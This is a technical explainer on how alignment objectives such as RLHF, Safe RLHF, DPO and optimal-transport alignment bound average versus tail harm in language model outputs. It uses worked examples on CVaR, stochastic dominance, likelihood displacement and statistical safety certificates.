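# Distribution-level and sample-level guarantees in aligning language model outputs

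## What a guarantee about single responses says, and what one about a distribution says

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each at random using probabilities it computes from the text so far, so the same question can get different answers. Alignment training shifts those probabilities towards answers that people want and away from harmful ones. Researchers state the goal of this training at one of two levels. A sample-level requirement applies to individual responses or pairs of responses. For example, no response may have a harm score above some limit, or the preferred response in each pair must score higher than the rejected one. A distribution-level requirement applies to the spread of scores over many responses, such as their average or the average of the worst 5%. The difference matters most for rare, severe harmful outputs, because a model can do well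 on average, and on nearly every response anyone looks at, and still produce them.

### The usual training objective

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a function that maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt $x$ and the action is the whole response $y$ (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In the standard setup, a prompt comes from a dataset, the model writes one response, and that response receives one score.

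The score comes from a reward model $r(x,y)$, a second network that learns from human comparisons. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one, and the network learns to give the chosen response the higher number. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

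The first term is the average reward over prompts from the dataset $D$ and responses from the policy. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage. A larger $\beta$ keeps the two policies closer. The penalty is included because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and unrestrained optimisation against it tends to produce responses that score well but serve users badly.

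Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated harmlessness from helpfulness by training a cost model $c(x,y)$ alongside the reward model. The cost model is trained on judgements of harmfulness, and its output is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. They first aimed to maximise expected reward subject to $c(x,y)\le 0$ for every response the policy might give, which is a sample-level constraint. They then replaced it with a distribution-level constraint, a cap on expected cost, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to make all potential responses safe. Even with better algorithms, almost no model could satisfy the original constraint exactly, because a language model gives every string some probability unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens.

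A cap on average cost is far easier to train on than a cap on every response, but it is much weaker, because a response with cost −3 makes room for one with cost +3. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticize expected-cost constraints on these grounds in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, arguing that very safe responses offset harmful ones, so the constraint does not protect against the low-probability tail.

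### Quantiles, tails and dominance

Let $C$ be the cost of a randomly drawn response. Its cumulative distribution function is $F_C(t)=P(C\le t)$, the share of responses that cost at most $t$. The quantile function reads the same curve in the other direction:

$$Q_C(u)=\inf\{t: F_C(t)\ge u\}.$$

So $Q_C(0.95)$ is the smallest cost that at least 95% of responses stay within.

Two measures of the bad end come from banking. For a tail fraction $\alpha$, the value at risk is the quantile at the edge of the tail, and the conditional value at risk is the average cost inside it:

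$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=Q_C(1-\alpha),\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}Q_C(u)\,du.$$

Some papers write $1-\alpha$ for the tail fraction, and papers that work with rewards use the lowest values instead of the highest. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, derived the second formula, for financial losses, by sorting the outcomes and averaging the worst $\alpha$ share of them. They called the result expected shortfall. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that expected shortfall and CVaR are the same quantity. At $\alpha=1$ it equals the mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it rises towards the largest possible loss. Spectral risk measures generalise it by weighting the quantiles more flexibly.

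First-order stochastic dominance compares two whole distributions. $X$ dominates $Y$ when

$$Q_X(u)\ge Q_Y(u)\ \text{ for all } u\in[0,1],\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad F_X(t)\le F_Y(t)\ \text{ for all } t.$$

The dominating distribution is preferable for rewards, but the dominated one is preferable for costs, so the safer model is the one whose cost quantiles are at or below the other's at every level. Its mean, VaR and CVaR are then no higher either, since each is a quantile or an average of quantiles. However, dominance is only a partial order, so if the quantile curves of two distributions cross, neither dominates. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) name this as the practical drawback of dominance.

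Dominance compares sorted lists of scores, so it can hold even when some pairs are in the wrong order. Suppose that the preferred responses to two prompts score 1 and 4, and the rejected responses to the same prompts score 2 and 0. Once sorted, the preferred scores (1, 4) exceed the rejected scores (0, 2) at each rank, so dominance holds, even though the rejected response to the first prompt outscores the preferred one. If every preferred response outscores its rejected partner, dominance always holds. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, write that alignment on pairs does not imply alignment at the distributional level. This is true of pairwise training in practice, which leaves some pairs in the wrong order, but it would not be true if every pair met the pairwise requirement.

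### Two models with the same average cost

Take two imaginary models. Every response from model A costs 1. Model B's responses cost 0, except for one in 10,000, which costs 10,000.

| Statistic | Model A | Model B | Safer by this statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 95% quantile (VaR, α = 5%) | 1 | 0 | B |
| Average of the worst 5% (CVaR, α = 5%) | 1 | 20 | A |
| Average of the worst 0.01% | 1 | 10,000 | A |
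| Share of responses costing more than 0.5 | 100% | 0.01% | B |
| Largest possible cost | 1 | 10,000 | A |

In 10,000 typical responses from B, the worst 5% are 500 responses. One has a cost of 10,000 and the other 499 have a cost of zero, so their average is 20. Neither model dominates the other, because B's quantiles are below A's up to the 99.99% mark and far above them after it.

Which model is safer therefore depends on the choice of statistic. That choice has no mathematical answer, because it depends on what the units of cost represent. If a cost of 1 is a slightly rude reply and 10,000 is a working recipe for a nerve agent, few people would choose B. If a cost of 1 is already a leaked home address, A does harm with every response, and B looks much better.

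The example generalizes to other numbers. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that for any cap $\mu$ on the mean and any higher threshold $\tau$, some distribution satisfies the cap but still exceeds $\tau$ with probability $\alpha$, as long as $\alpha\tau<\mu$. The distribution in their proof takes a value just above $\tau$ with probability $\alpha$ and is zero otherwise. Model B is this distribution with $\mu=1$, $\tau=9{,}999$ and $\alpha=1/10{,}000$.

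Quantiles have a different weakness, which is that they don't depend on how large the losses beyond them are. If the loss from B's one bad output rose from 10,000 to ten million, B's 95% quantile would still be 0. Acerbi and Tasche criticized the banks' use of VaR for this reason. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) makes the same objection to constraints that need hold only with high probability, since these allow violations of any size in a region of low probability. The objection applies to Entesari and Fazlyab's requirement, which replaces the mean with a limit on the fraction of safety examples that get worse by more than $\tau$. It applies less to their actual training, which uses a smoother substitute that grows with the size of each excess.

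Model B also exposes a trap in the definition of CVaR. Many texts describe it as the average cost of responses at or beyond the VaR threshold. For a smooth distribution that is correct. For B the threshold is 0, every response costs at least 0, and the description gives the average over all responses, which is 1 instead of 20. Liu and colleagues print this conditional average as their definition, in its reward form, and then optimise a variational formula that reads, for costs,

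$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

At $\eta=0$ this gives the correct 20. The discrepancy matters in practice because safety scores often take only a few distinct values. If a judge labels each response harmful (1) or harmless (0), and a share $p$ of responses is harmful, CVaR equals $p/\alpha$ when $p\le\alpha$, so it contains no information beyond the harm rate $p$.

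### Which distribution a claim is about

Even with the statistic settled, "the distribution of costs" is ambiguous, and papers that use the same formulas may be describing different things.

"Distribution" can mean the per-prompt distribution, which is the distribution of responses a model gives when sampled repeatedly on a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define risk this way, as the probability that a response to a given query is harmful. They contrast this with the usual approach to safety testing, which tries many prompts and draws one or a few responses to each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response to each of 313 harmful requests, always picking the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests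 got at least one harmful answer.

The pooled distribution is the distribution of costs from repeatedly drawing a prompt and then a response to it. Safe RLHF's expected cost is the mean of this distribution, and the dominance constraint in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* compares its quantiles. Liu and colleagues compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. If 99 prompts in 100 always get responses of cost 0 and the remaining prompt always gets a response of cost 100, the pooled CVaR at 5% is 20. The per-prompt CVaR is 0 for 99 prompts and 100 for the other, so its average is 1. The pooled CVaR is always at least as large as this average, because taking the worst 5% for each prompt is one way to pick 5% of the pool. Averaged per-prompt CVaR accounts for the risk of sampling an unusually bad response to a prompt, but it can be low even when some prompts always get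 bad responses.

Other claims concern a training dataset and don't directly describe what the model will write. Melnyk and colleagues compare the preferred and rejected responses in their data, scoring each by how much more probable it is under the new policy than under the reference policy. Entesari and Fazlyab also use a fixed dataset, of 5,000 prompts with safe answers, and measure how much less likely each answer has become. Some requirements mix the levels. In one application, Hounie and colleagues require the model to assign a refusal at least a set probability on every unsafe prompt. A high probability on one prompt can't offset a low probability on another, but the requirement for each prompt is still about probability.

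Finally, the distribution may be over users or their preferences. *Safe RLHF* and its successors average over whoever supplied the judgements, which has the same weakness as averaging over responses. A lemma in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares two policies, where switching from the first to the second gives everyone in the majority $\Delta$ more value and everyone in a minority of share $\varepsilon$ the same amount less. The average rises by $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$, so an average objective favours the second policy whenever the minority is under half. A separate line of work, which *Position* (2026) calls distributional pluralism, aims to make a model's outputs match the spread of preferences in a population. That goal concerns representation, so a model could meet it perfectly and still give dangerous responses in rare cases.

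### Three senses of "guarantee"

Papers on alignment use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength.

The weakest guarantee is that training optimised an objective, usually by minimising a loss that falls when the desired property improves. Constrained training often belongs in this category too. The common Lagrangian method puts a weight on the cost, raising the weight when the constraint is violated and lowering it when it is not. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that this secures the constraint only on average across training iterations. Entesari and Fazlyab correct each training step so that the model should stay within its limit throughout. They add that this holds for exact values of the constraint and its gradient, whereas real training estimates both from small batches, so sampling noise can push the model over the limit.

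A stronger claim is that the finished model meets the constraint in the population, meaning over the true distribution of prompts and responses and not just the sampled ones. This is a fact about the model, whether or not anyone has verified it, but it is only as good as the constraint. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues add up the cost quantiles at which the new policy improves on the reference policy, and require the total to reach a set amount. Models A and B each improve on the other by a total of 0.9999, so each would meet a required total of 0.9 with the other as its reference, though neither dominates. The researchers acknowledge that a positive total does not certify dominance.

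A certificate is a bound computed from held-out data that holds with stated confidence under stated assumptions. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, observe that *Safe RLHF* does not formally guarantee that its trained model satisfies the cost constraint. Their method trains on some prompts and uses the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's expected cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns no model. The method guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$, which the user chooses.

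The guarantee depends on the test's assumptions. The main version of the test uses Student's t-distribution, which requires the sample mean to be roughly normally distributed. That is a reasonable approximation when the sample is large enough, but 1,000 responses are far too few for model B. There is a 90% chance that all of them have a cost of 0, which would make the sample mean, the sample spread and the upper bound 0 as well. With a limit of 0.5 on expected cost and $\delta$ set to 5%, the test would pass model B about nine times in ten, although its true expected cost is 1.

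## Training on pairs of responses, and what it leaves uncontrolled

Training on pairs of responses gives the weakest kind of guarantee, which is that training has optimised an objective. A popular method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed as a simpler alternative to RLHF. It trains the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

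### From comparisons to a loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a reward and that only the difference between two rewards affects which response a person prefers:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 4 gives the better one a 98.2% chance.

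For any reward function, the RLHF objective (average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy) has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is far too expensive. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the equation for the reward instead:

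$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Write $s(x,y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The margin of a pair is $m=\beta\,[s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)]$, and the model's implied probability for the annotator's choice is $\sigma(m)$. Making the recorded choices as probable as possible then means minimising

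$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-m})\big].$$

A pair with a margin of zero has a loss of $\log 2\approx0.693$. The loss falls towards zero as the margin grows, and rises almost linearly as the margin becomes more negative.

Melnyk and colleagues interpret this loss as a relaxed version of a constraint on every pair in the dataset:

$$s(x,y_w)\ \ge\ s(x,y_l).$$

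The probability of the preferred response must grow, relative to the reference policy, by at least as large a factor as that of the rejected one. The untrained model already meets this constraint because every log-ratio starts at zero. Training is useful because it pushes the margins between the preferred and rejected log-ratios above zero.

Two well-known variants change the loss or the data. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared error that pulls every pair's margin towards the same target, which is ½ in the units used here. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues base the method of that name on a psychological theory of gains and losses. KTO needs only single responses marked desirable or undesirable, and compares the log-ratio of each with a reference point, the model's KL divergence from the reference policy.

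A model can meet the constraint and still give the rejected response the higher probability. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.1, and training moves them to 0.005 and 0.05. The margin is positive, but the model is still ten times as likely to write the rejected response. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that such cases were common in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). Open models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets. On one of these datasets, four models did so in 40% to 42% of pairs, or 53% to 54% after a correction for response length. Perfect optimisation on the true rates of human preference would typically have given at least 93% without the correction.

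The reference policy explains part of the difficulty. If it makes a short rejected response $e^{30}$ times as likely as a long preferred one, then with $\beta=0.1$ the margin must reach 3 before the trained policy favors the preferred response. The loss on that pair must therefore fall from 0.693 to below 0.05, even though any positive margin satisfies the constraint.

### When every pair is in order

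Suppose the constraint holds on every pair. Whenever a rejected response scores above a threshold $t$, its preferred partner does too, so at least as many preferred responses as rejected ones score above $t$. Since this is true for every $t$, the preferred scores dominate the rejected ones.

The converse fails, as in the earlier example where the preferred responses scored 1 and 4 and their rejected partners scored 2 and 0. If we swap the partners, each preferred response scores higher than the rejected one it is paired with, 1 against 0 and 4 against 2.

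A coupling of $X$ and $Y$ is a way of drawing $X'$ and $Y'$ together so that $X'$ has the same distribution as $X$ and $Y'$ has the same distribution as $Y$. A theorem associated with the mathematician Volker Strassen shows that $X$ dominates $Y$ if and only if there is a coupling in which $X'\ge Y'$ with probability one. When scores are single numbers, we can build this coupling by drawing $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking the quantiles $X'=Q_X(u)$ and $Y'=Q_Y(u)$.

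The two requirements therefore differ only in the choice of partners. The pairwise constraint must hold for the pairs in the dataset, where both responses answer the same prompt. Dominance needs only some set of pairs that works, and it may match a good answer about medication with a bad answer about tax. (Alignment via optimal transport, the method of Melnyk and colleagues, trains on the sorted pairs.)

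A log-ratio differs from the reward by a term that depends on the prompt. This term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, but not when comparing answers to different prompts. Adding 10 to both scores for the first prompt in the example changes no preference under the Bradley-Terry model, but the preferred scores become 11 and 4 and the rejected scores become 12 and 0, so dominance fails. Dominance holds under any such shift if every pair is in the right order, but a large enough shift for the prompt of any misordered pair will break it.

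Training on the averaged DPO loss does not guarantee dominance, because it can leave some pairs in the wrong order, but a low average loss brings the distributions close to it. If a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs is in the wrong order, then at every $t$ the share of preferred responses scoring at most $t$ exceeds the share of rejected ones by at most $\varepsilon$. Each pair in the wrong order has a loss of at least 0.693, so $\varepsilon$ is at most the mean loss divided by 0.693. With a mean loss of 0.0065, at most 0.94% of pairs are in the wrong order. That error is small in the middle of the distribution, but it is large enough that the bound does not limit how low the worst 0.01% of responses can score.

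### How the average hides a failure

Take 1,000 pairs and two models. The uneven model has a margin of 6 on 999 pairs and −4 on the remaining one. The even model has a margin of 4 on all 1,000. Only the even model meets the constraint, but its loss is higher:

$$\text{uneven: }\frac{999\times0.00248+4.018}{1000}\approx0.0065,\qquad \text{even: }0.0181.$$

The uneven model would still have the lower mean loss if its one failure worsened from −4 to −15. If that pair compares a refusal with working malware, choosing by mean loss would select the wrong model. The mean loss alone can rule out any failure among 1,000 pairs only if it is below 0.0007, and this threshold is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset.

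Each pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(-m)$ (up to a constant), which is 0.98 for the failing pair and 0.0025 for each of the others, so the failing pair gets about 400 times as much weight as any other pair. Further training will tend to correct the failure if the model can do so without losing margin elsewhere. Averaging over pairs becomes a problem when correcting one pair would reduce the margins of many others.

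IPO's squared error ranks the even model first, but mostly because it penalizes the uneven model's large margins on the pairs it gets right. With a target of ½, a margin of 6 is further from the target than a margin of −4, so each of the uneven model's correct pairs adds more to the loss than its wrong one.

### Responses that appear in no pair

The DPO loss depends on the probabilities of only two responses per comparison, but a language model can write vastly more. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to the preferred response to a prompt, 0.3 to the rejected one, and 0.2 to all other responses combined. Training could change these to 0.05, 0.001 and 0.949. The preferred response becomes 10 times less likely and the rejected one 300 times less likely, so the constraint holds by a wide margin. Dominance also holds because it compares the same two log-ratios. Neither requirement limits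 which responses make up the remaining 94.9%.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this effect, which they call likelihood displacement. They trained small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell by as much as 0.84, from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Their analysis links the effect to how similar the two responses are in the model's internal representations. When the representations are similar, raising the probability of one response and lowering that of the other partly cancel out. The probability goes instead to words that lie in the direction of the difference between the two representations, and these words can mean the opposite of the preferred response.

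They then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses. Both models were already fairly safe, so in more than 70% of pairs the rejected response was itself a refusal. DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least alike prevented the drop. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

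These results come from small models and, in the refusal experiment, from data in which most pairs provided little training signal. They are still strong evidence against treating a falling loss as proof of safer behaviour, because the refusal training was meant only to increase refusals. The problem also extends beyond DPO. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* that many margin-based objectives lower the likelihood of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one. They find that these objectives share the same local update directions and differ only in how heavily they weight them.

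Rare harmful outputs are especially likely to be missing from the data. If a model gives a harmful response to some prompt once in 10,000 tries, about one in 5,000 pairs of sampled responses to that prompt will include it. Training on other examples may still generalise and lower its probability, but the loss does not measure whether it has. Repeated sampling can reveal such outputs, as it did for Angell and colleagues.

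### Learning a target distribution

RLHF is partly protected against this because its KL penalty applies to responses the model generates during training. DPO uses RLHF's formula for the best policy but does not apply this penalty to the model's own responses. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the lack of regularisation as one motive for IPO, since DPO can converge to policies that always choose the same response. If the dataset records one choice per pair, with no contradictions, the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite margin and keeps falling as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero.

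Yun, Kim and colleagues trace the problem to the RLHF objective in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, later retitled *Beyond RLHF* (2025). If $\beta$ stays fixed, the learned model remains tied to the reference policy however much data it is trained on. If $\beta$ shrinks to zero as data accumulates, the solution collapses onto the responses with the highest reward. A collapsed model can be safe, since one that always gives the same safe answer has no harmful tail. However, it is a poor language model, and the preference data does not describe a collapsed distribution.

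They propose to assume that an ideal model $\pi^*$ exists and that people's choices reflect its probabilities:

$$\frac{P(a\succ b\mid x)}{P(b\succ a\mid x)}=\left(\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Training then aims to recover $\pi^*$. The first of their three methods resembles DPO without the reference policy inside the loss, and in practice adds a separate KL penalty. The second trains a small model of the preferences and uses it to produce soft labels in place of yes-or-no choices. The third is close to RLHF, with an extra term that rewards variety. They prove that for all three methods, the average KL divergence from $\pi^*$ to the learned model shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

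This is a distribution-level guarantee from pairwise data. If $\pi^*$ almost never gives a harmful response and the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$, the learned model's harm rate cannot be much above $\varepsilon$. The guarantee requires that the model class contain $\pi^*$ and that the comparisons cover the responses that matter. It also requires that, for any one prompt, no response be more than $e^{2R}$ times as probable as another. Making harmful responses very rare takes a large $R$, and the constants hidden in the bound depend exponentially on $R$, so the guarantee is weakest for the targets that make harmful responses rarest. It also assumes that people's choices reveal an ideal model that is safe.

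The experiments measure typical quality. When a 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained to summarize Reddit posts with the method closest to DPO, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones 59.0% of the time, compared with 55.6% for DPO. It also diverged less than half as much from the reference policy as the DPO model did. Neither the win rate nor the divergence measures what happened to the tail.

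### Whether a low loss means a correct order

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the share of response pairs that a model ranks in the wrong order, so DPO minimises a smooth surrogate, the logistic loss. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove that, for a broad class of models, coming close to the lowest achievable surrogate loss guarantees nothing about that share.

The proof uses a single pair of near-synonymous responses. Suppose every model in the class must give the two responses almost the same score. A model that scores them equally has a loss of 0.693, and the best model in the class, which separates them very slightly, has a loss only slightly lower. The tied model's excess loss is therefore close to zero. But Mohri and Zhong's convention counts a tie as an error when the second response is preferred, so the tied model's error rate is 100%.

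The paper's abstract describes this as a case where minimising the surrogate loss to zero leaves the ranking error high, but the theorem concerns the excess over the best achievable loss. A logistic loss near zero forces most pairs into the right order, because each wrongly ordered pair adds at least 0.693 to the total before averaging. The counterexample is also a minor safety concern, because confusing two near-synonyms rarely does harm.

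Mohri and Zhong also prove that, on a finite dataset with consistent labels, a model that can order every pair and scale up its scores without limit can drive both the loss and the ranking error to zero. Their negative theorem does not apply to such a model, because unlimited scaling would eventually separate even near-synonyms. However, the proof works by pushing the policy towards a deterministic one, which is the collapse that Yun and colleagues want to avoid.

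Their practical remedy is to require a minimum margin by replacing $m$ in the loss with $m-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is now the required margin. This adds a term to the bound for how far the model class falls short of that margin. For the near-synonym pair, the term is close to 1, so a fixed margin does not help in the case that motivated it. They therefore scale the margin with the difference in meaning between the responses, so near-synonyms need only a small one. This method, SA-DPO, won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of output quality.

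Even with a required margin, averaging can still favor a model that gets a pair wrong. With a required margin of 4, the uneven model in the 1,000-pair example has a loss of 0.135 and the even model 0.693, so the model with the wrong pair leads by a wider ratio than before. The shape of the loss matters more. Mohri and Zhong show that, for models of limited capacity, a cubic hinge loss gives better consistency guarantees than the logistic loss. The cubic hinge loss is the cube of any shortfall below a target margin, and zero once the target is met. With a target of 4, the even model's loss is 0 and the uneven model's is 0.512, so the even model does better. With a target of 6, their losses are 8 and 1, and the uneven model does better again.

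## Training for stochastic dominance of preferred over rejected responses

DPO compares each preferred response with the rejected response to the same prompt. Melnyk and colleagues' alignment via optimal transport (AOT) uses the same score as DPO, the log-ratio $s(x,y)$, but compares the distribution of preferred scores with the distribution of rejected scores. It trains the model so that the preferred scores stochastically dominate the rejected ones. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* offers AOT as an alternative to DPO's loss.

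### Unpaired and paired versions

Let $U$ be the log-ratio of a random preferred response and $V$ the log-ratio of a random rejected one. Unpaired AOT requires $U$ to dominate $V$. The preferred and rejected responses may answer different prompts, so the method suits datasets with one rated response per prompt, which DPO cannot use. Melnyk and colleagues trained on two such datasets, HelpSteer and BeaverTails. They summed each response's ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, then labelled responses above the median as preferred and the rest as rejected.

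Paired AOT needs both responses to each prompt. It starts by rearranging DPO's constraint on a pair:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}\ \ge\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Paired AOT requires the distribution of the preferred response's margin over the rejected one under the new policy to dominate the distribution of that margin under the reference policy. Each margin compares two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt-dependent term that can disrupt unpaired dominance cancels out.

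Paired dominance allows individual pairs to get worse. If two pairs have leads of 0 and 3 under the reference policy, and training changes them to 4 and 1, the sorted new leads (1, 4) exceed the sorted old leads (0, 3). Dominance holds, although the second pair's lead has fallen from 3 to 1.

### From the requirement to a loss

Dominance is a separate inequality at every quantile level, and gradient descent needs a single number to reduce. AOT therefore applies a penalty function $h$ to the gap at each level and averages the results. The function is large when the gap is negative and small when it is positive. If $h$ is convex, a theorem from Filippo Santambrogio's textbook on optimal transport gives

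$$\int_0^1 h\big(Q_U(t)-Q_V(t)\big)\,dt\;=\;\min_{\text{couplings}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[h(U'-V')\big].$$

The right side is an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to match one distribution to another when matching $u$ with $v$ costs $h(u-v)$. Optimal transport is usually expensive to compute, but problems on a single line have closed-form solutions, a convenience that Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, uses to approximate harder ones. With $n$ preferred and $n$ rejected responses, the solution is to sort both lists and match them by rank:

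$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h\big(u_{(i)}-v_{(i)}\big),$$

where $u_{(i)}$ and $v_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest scores in each list.

Matching the scores in sorted order minimizes the total of a convex function of the gaps. Take two preferred scores $u_1\le u_2$ and two rejected scores $v_1\le v_2$. Matching them in order gives the gaps $u_1-v_1$ and $u_2-v_2$. Crossing them gives $u_1-v_2$ and $u_2-v_1$, which have the same sum but are at least as far apart. The convex function's total is therefore at least as large for the crossed gaps, so uncrossing two matches never increases it. Repeated uncrossing ends with both lists matched in order.

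The theorem also implies that the AOT loss never exceeds the DPO loss on the same pairs with the same logistic penalty, because AOT uses the matching with the lowest penalty and the dataset's own pairing is one of the possible matchings. With one pair in the batch, the two losses are equal.

### A batch of four

The main experiments used the logistic penalty $h(d)=\log(1+e^{-\beta d})$ with $\beta=0.01$. Setting $\beta=1$ makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose that four prompts have preferred log-ratios of 2, −4, 4 and 1, and that their rejected log-ratios, in the same order, are 1, −1, −2 and 0. Sorting both lists gives:

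| Rank | Preferred | Rejected | Gap | Logistic penalty | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | −4 | −2 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

The AOT loss is the average penalty, 0.607. Matching by prompt instead gives gaps of 1, −3, 6 and 1, and a DPO loss of 0.919.

Dominance fails only at the lowest rank, which receives about three quarters of the total gradient weight. The next training step will therefore mainly raise the preferred response to the second prompt (−4) and lower the rejected response to the third prompt (−2), even though the third prompt already has the widest margin of the four. DPO would instead lower the rejected response to the second prompt, because that pair is in the wrong order.

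Sorting complicates the gradient slightly because the order depends on the model's parameters. Hard sorting ranks the scores and holds that order fixed when computing the gradient. Soft sorting uses a smooth blend of possible orders, so the gradient also reflects how the ranking would change. The choice made little difference when Llama-3-70B judged answer quality. Unpaired AOT scored 49.2 with hard sorting and 48.4 with soft sorting, while paired AOT scored 43.8 and 44.3.

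The loss depends only on the gaps, so AOT does not protect against likelihood displacement. Subtracting 5 from all eight log-ratios leaves the loss at 0.607, even though it makes every response, including the preferred ones, about 148 times less likely.

### What each penalty measures

The choice of $h$ determines how the penalty for a large failure in a few responses compares with the penalty for a small failure in many. The last two columns of this table show the penalties for a shortfall of 100 at 0.01% of quantile levels and for a shortfall of 1 at 1% of levels, with no shortfall elsewhere.

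| Penalty | $h(d)$ | What the average measures | Batch of four | 100 at 0.01% | 1 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 1 if $d<0$, else 0 | Share of quantile levels in violation | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Hinge | $\max(-d,0)$ | Average shortfall | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Squared hinge | $\max(-d,0)^2$ | Average squared shortfall | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Under the 0/1 penalty, the wide, shallow failure is 100 times worse than the deep, narrow one. Under the hinge, the two are equally bad, and under the squared hinge, the deep, narrow failure is 100 times worse. The hinge average is also the Wasserstein-1 distance (the average distance that scores must move) from $U$ to the nearest distribution that dominates $V$. The squared hinge average is the square of the corresponding Wasserstein-2 distance.

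Gradient descent cannot use the 0/1 penalty, because a small change in a score usually leaves the number of violations unchanged. The penalty is also not convex, so the transport theorem does not cover it. If the preferred scores are 0 and 2 and the rejected scores are 1 and 3, matching by rank gives two violations, but matching 0 with 3 and 2 with 1 gives only one. Melnyk and colleagues add that ignoring the size of violations could produce risky policies when full dominance cannot be achieved.

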